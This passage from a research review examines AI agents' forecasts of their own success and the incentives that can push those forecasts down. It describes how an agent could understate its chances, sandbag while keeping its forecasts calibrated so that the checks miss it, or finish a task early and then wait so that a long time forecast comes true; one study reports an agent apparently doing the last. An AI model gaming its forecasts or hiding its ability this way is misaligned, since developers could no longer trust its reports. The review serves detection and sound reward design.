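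Newer models make similar mistakes in a simulated home. *EmbodiedMonitor* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, on 100 tasks that ranged from simple gestures to sequences such as eating bread and then lying down. The simulator sometimes interfered, for example by making the agent drop what it was holding, so agents couldn't assume that an action had worked. Before starting, the models generally expected to complete nearly everything. They changed their forecast from one report to the next only 12.5% of the time, and most of the unchanged forecasts predicted complete success. When they did change one, it usually became much more accurate.

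By the last third of a task, the models overestimated how much they had completed by 11 to 22 points. One agent dropped its bread and concluded from its empty hand that it had eaten it, although the bread was visible on the floor.

The models' confidence was still informative. For predictions made before the models started a task, the AUROC was between 0.72 and 0.87, compared with 0.53 to 0.64 for the coding agents in Kaddour and colleagues' study. The household tasks varied more obviously in difficulty, which probably made them easier to rank. The two ranges also measure slightly different things, because Yang and colleagues asked each model how confident it was that its prediction was exactly right, and the model could predict partial success.

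### When failure costs a dollar

Barkan and colleagues' nine coding contracts, described earlier, show how models act on their forecasts when a failure costs as much as a success earns. The researchers drew the tasks from 271 that all the original models could solve and 193 that none could. They built one series for each of the 512 possible sequences of solvable and unsolvable tasks. On average, a model that accepted every contract would break even, while one that predicted its results perfectly would earn 50 cents per contract.

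The instructions again encouraged caution, telling the models to decline contracts they weren't confident about and to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence. But every model's average forecast was still above 50% at the ninth contract.

Some models nevertheless earned much more as they went along, especially the Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5. They did this mainly by accepting fewer contracts, since they became only slightly better at telling which tasks they could do. For example, suppose a model ranks ten contracts by its chance of success, and could complete four of the top five but only one of the bottom five. It earns nothing if it accepts all ten and three dollars if it accepts only the top five, even though its ranking is the same.

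A model that trusted its forecasts and cared only about average profit would accept every contract with a forecast above 50%. The models generally accepted contracts only at higher forecasts, which Barkan and colleagues interpret as risk aversion. They calculate its strength from the forecast at which a model switches from declining to accepting. If a model switches at 70%, it treats a 70% chance of gaining a dollar as balancing a 30% chance of losing one, so it weighs a loss 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3, times as heavily as an equal gain.

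A model that isn't risk-averse could also make the same choices if it states a 70% chance of success but acts as if the chance were 50%. Some of its overconfidence would then affect only its stated forecasts, not its decisions. The experiment can't distinguish this from risk aversion, because it infers the model's attitude to risk from those forecasts.

As in the BigCodeBench test, the models couldn't reason privately before forecasting. Agents that can might choose their contracts better.

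### Cases of understatement

*AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026) reports the clearest case of an agent underrating its work. In a preliminary study, agents were given a compiled program and its documentation, and tried to rebuild the program from scratch without internet access. Each agent then scored its own work from 0 to 100, and the study compared that score with the result of hidden tests. Claude Opus 5 usually scored itself too low, typically by more than ten points. On two runs that earned 99.5% and 96.7%, it gave itself 86%. GPT-5.6 Sol consistently scored itself too high, sometimes in the mid-90s for work that earned less than 50%.

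Opus 5's low self-scores don't necessarily mean that it is more modest than other models. An earlier model, Opus 4.8, averaged about 65% on tasks of this kind and overrated itself by about 20 points, so its average self-score was roughly 85%. Opus 5 achieved about 97%. If it typically scored itself more than ten points too low, its usual self-score was probably in the mid-80s or below. The self-scores may therefore have barely changed while the work improved a great deal. The comparison is rough because the two models answered slightly different questions, but the forecasts of Qwen3.5-9B and Tmax-9B also differed little.

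Agents also have almost no room to overrate work that is nearly perfect. On the hardest program, by contrast, the source code of the PHP programming language, Opus 5 and Sol both estimated their scores at around 70%, but actually scored 7% and 14.5%. If agents keep improving and their forecasts don't rise to match, tests will show more underconfidence even if nothing rewards it.

Agents are also cautious when they forecast how long a task will take. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko had three agents forecast their times on each of 222 tasks, then timed the agents in separate runs without a time limit.

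| Agent | Share of forecasts that were too long | Typical ratio of forecast to actual time |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 63% | 1.3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 66% | 1.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | about 3 |

The agents overestimated how long their tasks would take, whereas people tend to underestimate. Nothing in the experiment rewarded the agents for finishing early, so there is no reason to suspect that they inflated their forecasts deliberately. A preliminary study with older models suggests a simpler explanation, at least for those models, which is that they gave similar forecasts regardless of how fast they worked. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 both forecast roughly an hour and a half for most tasks. Opus 4.8 took 85 minutes on average, so its forecasts looked fairly accurate. GPT-5.5 took 17.5 minutes, so its forecasts were about four times too long.

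If an agent forecasts that a task will take a long time, it can easily make the forecast come true by waiting. When Ofengenden and Andriushchenko asked GPT-6 Astra to work for a set period, it finished within 5% of that time in 63% of its runs. But in 14 of the 158 runs they could classify, it appeared to finish the task and then slept. If a developer rewarded agents for finishing when they said they would, an agent could forecast a long time, complete the task early and then wait.

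Some older models acted underconfidently without stating any forecast. *Do frontier LLMs know what they know*, an interim report on the forum LessWrong, describes a game in which a model can answer a question itself or pass it to a teammate, and tries to maximise the team's correct answers. It reports that Grok-3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash passed on too many questions, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered too many. The pattern was similar when there was no teammate and the models could only answer or skip.

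### Do agents know anything special about themselves?

An agent's forecasts may reflect beliefs about itself or only a general impression of the task. Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested this in *Strangers to Themselves* by changing who the question was about. They measured how models behaved in nine evaluations, including one of how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. They then asked the models to predict how that behaviour would vary between situations, and calculated the correlation between the predictions and the behaviour.

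When the models saw the exact test questions and predicted their own behaviour, the correlation between their predictions and their actual behaviour averaged 0.24. When they were asked about capable AI agents in general, the correlation was 0.28, which isn't significantly different. Averaging other models' predictions about themselves gave 0.35. Larger and newer models didn't show clearly better self-knowledge.

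Most of these evaluations concern behaviour such as lying or breaking rules. Only one, called Capability, concerns success.

| Method of predicting a model's results on the Capability test | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's predictions about itself | 0.43 |
| The model's predictions about AI agents in general | 0.40 |
| Other models' predictions about themselves | 0.62 |
| Other models' actual results | 0.83 |

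A developer trying to predict where a model would do well could therefore have learned more from other models' results than from asking it. But this test is weak evidence that models lack knowledge of their own strengths, because they mostly did worse on the same subjects. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that only about 4% of the variation that could be measured reliably was specific to one model, which left very little self-knowledge for the test to detect.

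Models differ much more on some of the terminal tasks. On one involving authentication, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both forecast an 88% chance of success, but Qwen failed all 32 attempts and GLM succeeded in 26. On a task involving MLflow, a machine-learning tool, their forecasts also differed. Qwen forecast 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM forecast 96% and succeeded 29 times. Suvarna and colleagues chose these two tasks as illustrations, so the tasks don't show which pattern is more common.

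Kaddour and colleagues also found that different models shared this optimism. For 87% of the coding tasks, GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 agreed before the work began on whether an attempt would succeed, where any forecast above 50% counted as a prediction of success. Only 13% of those shared predictions were right.

Models mainly give more flattering answers about themselves than about AI agents in general. In Blandfort and Pawar's experiments, models predicted less harmful behaviour and higher scores on the Capability test for themselves, which may contribute to overconfidence. A bias towards their own work seems a less likely explanation for overconfidence. In a small test by Kaddour and colleagues, GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own patches 23 points higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's patches 19 points higher than its own. GPT's patches succeeded more often in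 the main experiment, so both models may have recognised better work.

Some evidence suggests that models can use information about their own confidence. Ackerman (2025), in *Evidence for Limited Metacognition in LLMs*, used the game with the teammate to avoid relying on what models say about themselves. He recorded which questions each model answered correctly, then checked whether it was more likely to answer those questions itself in the game. He adjusted for clues that anyone could use, such as the topic and length of a question. Many models showed the expected pattern, and newer ones generally showed it more strongly. But the relationship was weak, with a partial correlation of at most 0.3 across 17 models and four sets of questions.

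That figure may underestimate the models' self-knowledge, because a model can be confident and wrong. For models whose answer probabilities were available, Ackerman also tested whether they passed on the questions where those probabilities were most evenly spread. This relationship was stronger, reaching nearly 0.5 for the best model. Some models, GPT-5 most of all, also seemed biased against passing, regardless of their confidence. An agent can therefore have some information about its chances and still not use it well.

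Limited self-knowledge also makes it harder for an agent to sandbag precisely. Suppose a model wants to score 50% on a test of 100 questions. It thinks it can answer 90 of them but can answer only 60. It deliberately fails 40 of the 90 and tries the other 50, but gets only about 33 of those right. Barkan and colleagues argue that overconfident models would miss their targets like this, and that evaluators would probably notice. An agent doesn't need this self-knowledge to lowball its chances under the surprise bonus.

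### Without a reward for beating the forecast

None of these experiments rewarded agents for beating their forecasts. The contracts paid a dollar for success whether the model had forecast 51% or 99%, and in most of the other tests the researchers just asked for a number. The results therefore show how agents forecast when they gain nothing from a low number, but they are little evidence of what an agent would learn to forecast if developers trained it with a bonus for beating its forecast.

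An overconfident agent could gain a lot by lowering its forecasts. If Gemini 3 Pro had been scored with the surprise bonus on its patch reviews, it would have lost an average of 0.55 points per task, because it estimated a 77% chance of success and succeeded 22% of the time. Stating 0% every time would have earned it an average of 0.22 points. Models can adjust their stated confidence when a prompt gives them a reason to, as they did when a higher number helped them get selected. They might plausibly lower it for a reward too, but the experiments in this section didn't test that.

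Developers' checks for sandbagging also don't show whether agents understate their chances, because an agent can give a low forecast and still do its best. Anthropic reports that its monitoring of Claude Mythos 5.1 found no sandbagging. It also found that this model follows instructions to assert things it knows to be false more often than other recent Claude models do, so an operator who wanted low forecasts might be able to get them by asking.

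Overconfidence can hide lowballing. Suppose an agent believes it has a 90% chance of success but states 70% because lower forecasts earn more reward. If it succeeds only half the time, a benchmark would show it to be overconfident by 20 points, even though it is understating its belief by 20 points. If a surprise bonus with a weight of 0.4 were added to a Brier score, an agent that responded perfectly to the reward would make exactly this forecast. A developer who had previously seen forecasts of 90% would think the new reward had improved the agent's calibration. If the agent later improved until it succeeded 90% of the time, it would still state 70%, and the benchmark would then show the understatement.

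## Can training produce honest self-forecasts?

Training that rewards accurate forecasts can remove most of a model's overconfidence, at least on tasks like those it trained on. The improvement is smaller on unfamiliar tasks, and most of the evidence comes from small models that state their confidence after answering a question, not before starting a long task. These models also started out overconfident, so the experiments don't show whether training would raise forecasts that an earlier reward had pushed too low.

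### Rewarding the answer and the forecast together

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model, with a reward of one point for a correct answer and zero for a wrong one, minus the Brier loss on its stated confidence. Failing on purpose never increases this reward. They trained one copy on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, two thirds of which lacked at least one passage needed for the answer, and another on 15,000 maths problems. The table compares these copies with the untrained model and with copies rewarded only for correct answers.

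| Training questions | Reward | Accuracy, similar tasks | Calibration error, similar tasks | Accuracy, other tasks | Calibration error, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | None (untrained) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| HotpotQA | Success only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA | Success and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths | None (untrained) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
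| Maths | Success only | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths | Success and Brier | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On unrelated tasks, training on success alone made calibration worse than no training. Adding the Brier score cut the error roughly in half, but stated confidence was still more than 20 points off on average. When the researchers sampled several answers to the same unfamiliar question, the model's confidence in them often added up to more than 100%, even though only one could be right.

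Most of the improvement in calibration came from the reward rather than from the analysis of uncertainty that the model wrote before stating a number. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained only on success for the same analysis, its calibration error on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. The model trained with the Brier score had an error of 0.09 even without the analysis.

Lee and Lee (2026) found a larger loss of accuracy in a later study, *RL-ARC*, which trained three models on maths with the same reward. Accuracy was lower than with training on success only, by two points for Qwen2.5-7B, less than one for Qwen3-8B and seven for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The reward gives models only a weak incentive to improve on tasks where their chance of success is low, which may have slowed learning.

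Wu and colleagues arrived at the same reward by averaging over abstention thresholds, so their results also test it. They used it to train Qwen3-4B on maths and tested the model on BeyondAIME, a set of 100 very hard problems. Smoothed calibration error was 0.18, compared with 0.56 after training on success only, and accuracy was slightly higher, at 40% rather than 36%. The AUROC was 0.90, well above GPT-5's 0.71, although GPT-5 solved far more of the problems.

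Wu and colleagues then asked the model obscure factual questions, and it answered only 6% correctly. They describe calibration as a skill that transfers to new subjects, and the model did get better at ranking its answers, with AUROC rising from 0.56 before training to 0.70 after. But its calibration error was still 0.46. Because the model was nearly always wrong, it had little room to understate its chances, so nearly all of that error must have been overconfidence.

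### Training only the stated number

Li and colleagues leave the answer alone and train only the confidence. In their method, ConfTuner, the model answers a question and then assigns a probability to each number from 0 to 100 that it might state. If *π*ᵢ is the probability of stating *i*%, and *y* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

Σ *π*ᵢ (*y* − *i*/100)².

Suppose a model is equally likely to state 70% or 90%, and its answer is wrong. The loss is the average of 0.49 and 0.81, or 0.65, and training reduces it by making the model more likely to state lower numbers. Training on this loss never rewards one answer over another, so it doesn't encourage the model to answer wrongly on purpose.

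Training with ConfTuner took only 2,000 HotpotQA questions, with one answer to each, and four minutes on four graphics processors. Average calibration error over five datasets fell from 0.28 to 0.11 for a Llama model, from 0.44 to 0.19 for Ministral and from 0.38 to 0.29 for Qwen2.5. The method worked less well for the Qwen model, whose error was still 0.42 on HotpotQA, the dataset it had trained on.

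This kind of training matches the forecasts to the model's ability at the time. If developers later make the model better at the tasks without retraining its confidence, its forecasts will probably be too low. Using reinforcement learning to train ability and confidence together avoids this, because the training adjusts the forecasts as the model improves. Damani and colleagues suggest that training forecasts while ability changes may also be why their model's calibration carried over to new tasks better than a separately trained classifier's.

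### Forecasting a whole task

An agent may take dozens of actions before anyone knows whether it has succeeded. Hathidara therefore rewards the forecast that the agent states at each step for how well it matches the final outcome. The agent attempts each task six times. If *Y* is the outcome of an attempt and *r* the reward for a forecast made during it, training strengthens or weakens what the agent did at that step in proportion to

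(*Y* − average *Y*) + (*r* − average *r*),

where the averages are taken over the six attempts.

Hathidara trained Qwen2.5-7B in this way on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks, using four versions of the reward. Before training, the agent forecast a 48% chance of success on average but succeeded in only 20% of its attempts. Training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to between 0.05 and 0.12, while the success rate stayed at 19% to 20%. A control agent, rewarded for stating its confidence in the right format but not for accuracy, remained as badly calibrated as before training.

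Much of this improvement came from learning how rare success was. Failed attempts lasted longer, so they contributed more steps. Only about 5% of all steps belonged to successful attempts. An agent that stated 5% at every step would have had almost no calibration error and a Brier loss of about 0.05. The four trained agents had losses between 0.044 and 0.054, so by this measure they did little or no better than that agent would have.

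The first three steps are a fairer test because long failed attempts don't dominate them. On those steps, the AUROC rose from 0.69 to between 0.74 and 0.79. Among the 10% of these early forecasts with the highest confidence, the share from successful attempts rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%.

The agents had mostly learned to predict which tasks they would fail, and to do so earlier in an attempt. In one test, in which the agent always chose its most likely output, its first forecast before training was exactly 50% on all 64 tasks. After training, its first forecasts distinguished easier tasks from harder ones. But Hathidara found no detectable improvement in how well forecasts distinguished successful from failed attempts at the same task. The AUROC was 0.61 before training and between 0.59 and 0.66 afterwards. In a second environment, TextWorld, early forecasts became better at distinguishing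 successful from failed attempts, but the study couldn't establish that the accuracy reward was the cause.

Knowing which tasks are hard helps an engineer decide whether to delegate, but it helps much less if she wants to stop an attempt that is going badly and start again.

A much simpler predictor can also do about as well as the trained forecasts. In separate experiments, Hathidara trained agents on recordings of earlier attempts in three environments, then tried to predict their success using only the number of steps taken so far and the length of the agent's output.

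| Environment | Agent's confidence before training | Agent's confidence after training | Step number and output length |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| TextWorld | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| WebShop (simulated shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

The figures are AUROCs. In two of the three environments, the simple predictor ranked steps better than the agent's own confidence did. But the agents had learned more than step number and length could explain. After Hathidara controlled for both, the trained forecasts still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained ones were close to chance.

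Developers who can check only the final result of a task may also want to know how confident the model is in each part. Wu and colleagues had a model state its confidence in every step of a maths solution, then combined these numbers into one forecast to score. Multiplying them lets overconfident steps go unnoticed, because ten steps at 80% still give a suitably low forecast of 11%. Using the lowest number instead forces the model to identify its weakest step. This improved calibration on individual steps (an error of 0.26 instead of 0.31) but made the forecast for the whole answer slightly worse.

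### How a reward can lean towards low forecasts

A proper score can still penalise errors in one direction more than errors in the other. Under any proper score, an agent with a chance of success *p* that states *q* loses, on average,

∫ₚ^*q* (*t* − *p*) *v*(*t*) d*t*,

where *v*(*t*) sets how heavily the score penalises errors around *t*. For the Brier score, *v* is 2 everywhere. Tan and colleagues construct two families of scores in which *v* varies. In one, *v* is proportional to 1/(1/*k* + *t*), which falls as *t* rises and makes overstatement cheaper. In the other, it is proportional to 1/(1/*k* + 1 − *t*), which makes understatement cheaper. A larger *k* gives a stronger lean.

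The table shows the average loss from misstating a 70% chance by 20 points. The last row is for the reward that weights all of Kalai and colleagues' bets equally. Tan and colleagues place this reward at the underconfident end of their range.

| Reward | Stating 90% | Stating 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Success only | 0 | 0 |
| Leans towards overconfidence, *k* = 1000 | 0.004 | 0.006 |
| Leans towards overconfidence, *k* = 4 | 0.018 | 0.024 |
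| Success and Brier score | 0.040 | 0.040 |
| Leans towards underconfidence, *k* = 4 | 0.081 | 0.049 |
| Equal weight on all bets | 0.130 | 0.047 |

The lean matters because real forecasts vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose an agent has a 70% chance of success, and its forecasts land 20 points above or below its aim, equally often. It should still aim for 70% under the Brier score, but under the equal-weight reward it does best by aiming for 60%, stating 80% half the time and 40% the other half. Its forecasts would then be 10 points too low on average, even though the score is proper.

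When Tan and colleagues trained models on these rewards, calibration bias generally moved in the expected direction, except for Qwen3 on DeepMath, where badly formatted answers again distorted the results. However, on BigMath the equal-weight reward produced a well-calibrated model rather than an underconfident one, presumably because the model had started out overconfident. If a developer reused this reward on a later model that was already well calibrated, that model might understate its chances of success.

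Developers also add terms to a reward for practical reasons, and these can move the best forecast itself. To stop forecasts from collapsing to 0% or 100%, Hathidara added 0.4*q*(1 − *q*) to the Brier reward in some runs. Setting the slope of the expected reward to zero shows that the best forecast is then

*q* = (*p* + 0.2)/1.4.

This turns a 70% chance into a forecast of 64%, a 90% chance into 79% and a 5% chance into 18%. Over all steps, the agent trained with this reward stated 16% on average when the true rate was about 5%, close to the formula's prediction. In the first three steps, however, it stated 19%, which almost exactly matched the true rate, while the formula predicts 28%.

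Two of Hathidara's agents did understate their early chances. Their reward included a different term, which encouraged forecasts to differ from the group's average. In the first three steps they put their chances of success at 10% to 11%, but 19% to 20% of attempts succeeded. This is probably partly because most of the forecasts in training came from long, failed attempts, so a low forecast was usually right. If an agent doesn't distinguish well between early and late steps, scoring every step equally will pull its early forecasts down. Giving each attempt the same total weight, however long it lasts, might prevent this.

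Lee and Lee's own method contains a less obvious pull towards low forecasts. The model states its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer. If the answer is wrong, it pays a penalty for having been confident in its reasoning, and if the answer is right, it pays a penalty for any gap between the two numbers. Each penalty on its own would leave the best answer forecast unchanged. With both, a model does best by keeping its reasoning confidence low in case it is wrong, then lowering its answer confidence to reduce the gap in case it is right. If both penalties have weight λ, the best answer forecast is

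*q* = *p* / (1 + λ*p*(1 − *p*)).

With a weight of 1, a model with a 70% chance of being right should state 58%. Lee and Lee report lower calibration error on unfamiliar tasks than with Damani and colleagues' reward (0.16 to 0.19 across the three models, compared with 0.20 to 0.28). They attribute this to the model accounting for flaws in its reasoning. Part of the improvement could instead come from the model stating lower confidence in general, which would help any overconfident model.

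The choice of training examples can have a similar effect. Only 7% of Hathidara's recorded shopping data came from successful attempts, but the training set was adjusted to contain 35%, which would push forecasts up. If an agent succeeded 90% of the time and a developer added failures to its training data until they made up half of the examples, the agent would learn to understate its chances.

### Rules for designing the reward

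The most important rule for preventing lowballing is never to reward an agent for exceeding its own forecast. A developer could break this rule by accident when choosing a baseline for reinforcement learning. Training usually subtracts a baseline from each reward to strengthen whatever did better than expected, and the agent's own forecast seems like a natural choice. But a baseline is harmless only if the output being trained can't change it. If the developer trains the forecast itself on the outcome minus the forecast, the agent is rewarded for beating its forecast and can earn more by forecasting lower. The forecast is safe in principle as a baseline for training the actions that come after it, since they can't change what the agent has already said.

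The average result of several attempts at the same task is a safer baseline. If the agent fixes seven bugs out of ten attempts, each success counts as +0.3 and each failure as −0.7, whatever the agent forecast. Damani and colleagues trained models with such group averages, as did Hathidara, and in both studies the models became better calibrated with little or no loss of success. Neither study tried the agent's own forecast as the baseline, so the case against rewarding an agent for beating its forecast still rests on the arithmetic and on what people do under similar incentives.

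Developers should also make success worth at least as much as the largest forecasting penalty. This rule has the most direct experimental support. Before training, they can write out the expected reward, including every added term, and check which forecast maximises it. They should then measure calibration bias as well as AUROC, because AUROC alone may not reveal a faulty reward. In Hathidara's shopping experiments, six ways of scoring confidence all gave AUROCs between 0.82 and 0.88, even though one of them, absolute error, isn't a proper scoring rule.

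A more cautious option is to have a separate model with no stake in the result make the forecast, instead of the agent that does the work. Several studies have tested how accurate such forecasters are.

- Damani and colleagues trained a second model to judge the first one's answers. On maths it ranked them better than the first model's own confidence did (an AUROC of 0.78 compared with 0.67), but on unrelated tasks it did worse (0.55 compared with 0.60).
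- Wu and colleagues used the critic, a network that some forms of reinforcement learning train to predict the reward. Its calibration error on BeyondAIME was only 0.06, but on the factual questions it was 0.67, worse than the model's stated confidence.
- Li and colleagues trained a small Llama model to forecast whether GPT-4o's answers were right. Its calibration error was 0.10, compared with 0.16 for GPT-4o's own confidence.

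A separate forecaster therefore seems most useful when the developer can train it on the kind of work the agent will do. It also adds the cost of a second model.

There is a good argument for hiding the forecaster's prediction from the working agent. An agent that sees a forecast of 20% might give up early, or fail on purpose if any part of its reward depends on the forecast being accurate. The forecaster may also need to work without seeing the agent's notes. If the developer rewards the agent for beating the forecast, and the forecaster reads those notes, the agent can lower the target by expressing doubt in them. None of these studies compared hidden forecasts with visible ones, or tested whether agents learn to influence a forecaster in this way.

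## How can lowballing be told apart from honest doubt?

A developer who suspects an agent of understating its chances can start by comparing its forecasts with its results. Suppose the agent states 50% on each of 100 bugs and fixes 70. If its forecasts were right, it would fix about 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5, so 70 is four standard deviations above that. A result that high would happen by chance about once in 25,000 times.

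Smaller understatements take more tasks to detect. Let *q* be the stated forecast, *p* the true success rate and *n* the number of tasks. If the forecast is right, the observed success rate has a standard error of √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). A developer who flags any agent whose success rate is more than 1.96 standard errors from its forecast will wrongly flag about 5% of accurate agents. To have an 80% chance of flagging an agent whose forecasts really are wrong, the developer needs

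*n* = [(1.96√(*q*(1 − *q*)) + 0.84√(*p*(1 − *p*))) / (*p* − *q*)]².

If an agent states 50% and succeeds 60% of the time, detecting the gap takes ((0.98 + 0.41)/0.1)², or about 190 tasks. Halving the gap roughly quadruples the number, so detecting a five-point understatement takes about 780 tasks. A one-point understatement takes nearly 20,000. Adding a surprise bonus with weight 0.02 to a Brier score encourages a one-point understatement, which a developer is much more likely to find by reading the reward formula than by studying the results.

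These have to be different tasks. Running the same few bugs repeatedly adds less information, because an agent tends to fix some of them nearly every time and others almost never. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* analysed a dataset of 17 models and found that about 70% of the variation in outcomes was between different pairings of model and task. The rest was between attempts by one model at one task. If the same were true of this agent and it gave a 50% chance of success on every task, ten attempts at each of 140 tasks would give the developer about as much information as one attempt at each of 190.

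A record like this can show that forecasts are too low, but not why. The agent may be lowballing or underconfident, the tasks may have been easier than they looked, or the agent may have improved since its developers last trained its forecasts.

### Accurate forecasts, hidden ability

Lowballing is harder to detect when an agent that could fix 70% of the bugs says it will fix 40% and then fixes only 40%. Its forecasts are perfectly calibrated, so testing it on more tasks would only make the developer more confident that 40% is right. The agent controls both the forecasts and the results, so comparing them can't reveal what it could have done.

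Other measures of forecast quality can even improve, as they did for the model that learned to give up on hard questions. Suppose the agent deliberately fails three of every seven bugs, stating 0% on those and an honest 70% on the rest. It still fixes 40% overall and is still calibrated. But its AUROC is higher than if it had done its best and stated 70% on every bug (about 0.86 instead of 0.5), and its average Brier loss is lower (0.12 instead of 0.21).

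Only an independent measure of the agent's best performance would reveal the missing 30 points. *Propensities Please* (2026) similarly notes that sandbagging in general is hard to detect because it is defined relative to an ability that may be unknown. The obstacle is getting the agent to do its best. If the developer could do that, about 20 bugs would usually be enough to tell a 70% success rate from 40%.

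Several checks can help separate the possible reasons for a forecast of 40%. The table shows what each would ideally find.

| Reason for stating 40% | Usual success rate | Forecast when low ones stop paying | Bets it accepts on its own success | Success rate at its best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowballing | 70% | 70% | Those that need up to a 70% chance | 70% |
| Underconfidence | 70% | 40% | Those that need up to 40% | 70% |
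| Sandbagging | 40% | 40%, unless failing stops paying too | Those that need up to 40%, unless winning is worth more than hiding its ability | 70% |
| Honest caution | 40% | 40% | Those that need up to 40% | 40% |

### Changing what the forecast is worth

The most direct check for lowballing is to keep the tasks the same and change the reward. A developer could have the agent forecast its success on the same bugs under the surprise bonus and under a Brier score, in separate runs so that it can't remember its earlier answers. If its forecasts are higher under the Brier score but its success rate is the same, the bonus was lowering its forecasts. If its success rate is higher too, it was probably also holding back on the work under the bonus. *Do LLMs Know They Are Being Tested?* (2025) recommends this kind of design, varying only the wording of the incentive, to distinguish a change in ability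 from a change in how cautiously a model answers.

This check needs fewer tasks than comparing forecasts with results, because the developer compares two forecasts for each bug and doesn't have to estimate a success rate from passes and failures. If the difference between the two forecasts has a standard deviation of 20 points across bugs, just over 30 bugs are enough to detect an average shift of ten points. Checking whether the success rate changed still takes many more bugs.

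The check assumes that the agent understands the new incentive. In *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026), models chose from a menu of truthful and distorted reports. When the menu listed each report's expected payoff, they nearly always chose the one with the highest payoff. They chose the truthful report much less often when they had only a description of the auditing rule. So if a prompt describes a new scoring rule and the forecasts don't change, the agent may not have worked out what the rule rewards. Spelling out the payoffs avoids this problem, but then a change may show only that the agent can follow an incentive when someone points it out. Rewording a prompt can also affect the work itself, as Arghal and colleagues found when accuracy fell in their game for reasons they couldn't establish.

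A bigger problem is that an agent may lowball out of habit. If reinforcement learning has taught it to state low numbers, telling it that low numbers are no longer rewarded may have no effect. The developer could instead train two copies from the same starting point, one with the suspect reward and one without, and compare their forecasts on the same tasks. This costs much more, but it measures how the reward affects forecasts whether or not the agent understands the reward. The comparison wouldn't show whether the reward taught the agent to misstate its beliefs or changed the beliefs themselves. A developer who only wants accurate forecasts may not need to know, since the remedy in either case is to change the reward.

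Changing the stakes can also test whether an agent is willing to sandbag, or deliberately hold back its performance. *Propensities Please* gives models data-analysis questions, either alone or with a note that presents them as part of a fictional test for dangerous capabilities. A lower score with the note suggests that the model would sandbag if it believed the test was real, but doesn't show that it sandbagged on any other test.

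### Comparing forecasts with bets

An agent's bets can reveal a belief that it hides in its forecasts, but they also depend on its attitude to risk. Suppose an agent states a 40% chance of success, believes 70%, and weighs losses 2.3 times as heavily as gains, as in the earlier example of the coding contracts. It will accept only bets that would break even at a chance of about 50% or less. A developer who ignored risk aversion would conclude that the agent believes 50%, and would estimate the understatement at 10 percentage points instead of 30.

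The developer can remove this problem by offering a choice between two bets with the same prizes. One pays if the agent fixes the bug, and the other is a lottery that pays with a known probability, such as 60%. An agent that believes its chance of fixing the bug is 70% should bet on the fix, however much it dislikes losing, while an agent that believes its chance is 40% should choose the lottery. Varying the lottery's probability would show where the agent switches. This still assumes that the agent cares about the prizes and won't give some of them up to keep its bets consistent with its stated forecast.

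Agreement between a model's statements and its choices is easier to misread than disagreement. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence, then asked them whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". In most of the eight combinations of model and question set he first tested, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.13. The probabilities the models assigned to their possible answers, after adjustment for calibration, predicted the choice and correctness about equally well.

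A model can therefore act consistently on a forecast that is a poor guide to its chances. This doesn't matter for detecting lowballing, since a sincerely underconfident agent should act on its low forecast. But Kumaran also found that changing the internal activity associated with stated confidence in one model, Gemma 4, changed how often it declined to answer. If training that lowers an agent's forecasts also makes it less willing to act, its bets will match its forecasts, and comparing the two won't reveal the effect of the reward.

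### Asking someone else

A developer can also compare the agent's forecast with one from a source that has no incentive to lowball. The simplest such forecast is the agent's past success rate on the same task. In the 17-model dataset, that rate predicted the outcome of another attempt with an AUROC of 0.89 and a Brier score of 0.103. Adding information from the attempt itself raised the AUROC to 0.92 and left the Brier score almost unchanged.

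For new tasks, other agents' results can serve as a guide. Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Psychometrics*, borrow a method from the design of school exams. They give each agent an ability θ and each task a difficulty β, and estimate the agent's chance of success as

1/(1 + e^(β − θ)).

One method estimates an agent's ability by adding a number for its language model to one for its scaffold, the software that gives the model its tools and instructions. It also predicts the difficulty of untried tasks from the problem statement, the existing code, the tests and a reference solution. An agent whose ability exceeds a task's difficulty by 0.85 has a 70% chance of success. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* cites an AUROC of 0.84 for this method on new coding tasks, or 0.79 using only the problem statement.

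That is much better than the 0.53 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found for coding agents' own forecasts. But the comparison overstates the outside method's advantage, because the method's figure pools agents of very different abilities, and strong agents are easy to tell from weak ones. The two studies also used different benchmarks.

Models predict each other at least as well as they predict themselves. In *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025), Qwen2.5-72B learned to predict whether Llama3-70B's answers were right, and did so better than Llama itself. Blandfort and Pawar likewise found that a model given another model's record predicted that model's behaviour slightly better than the model itself did.

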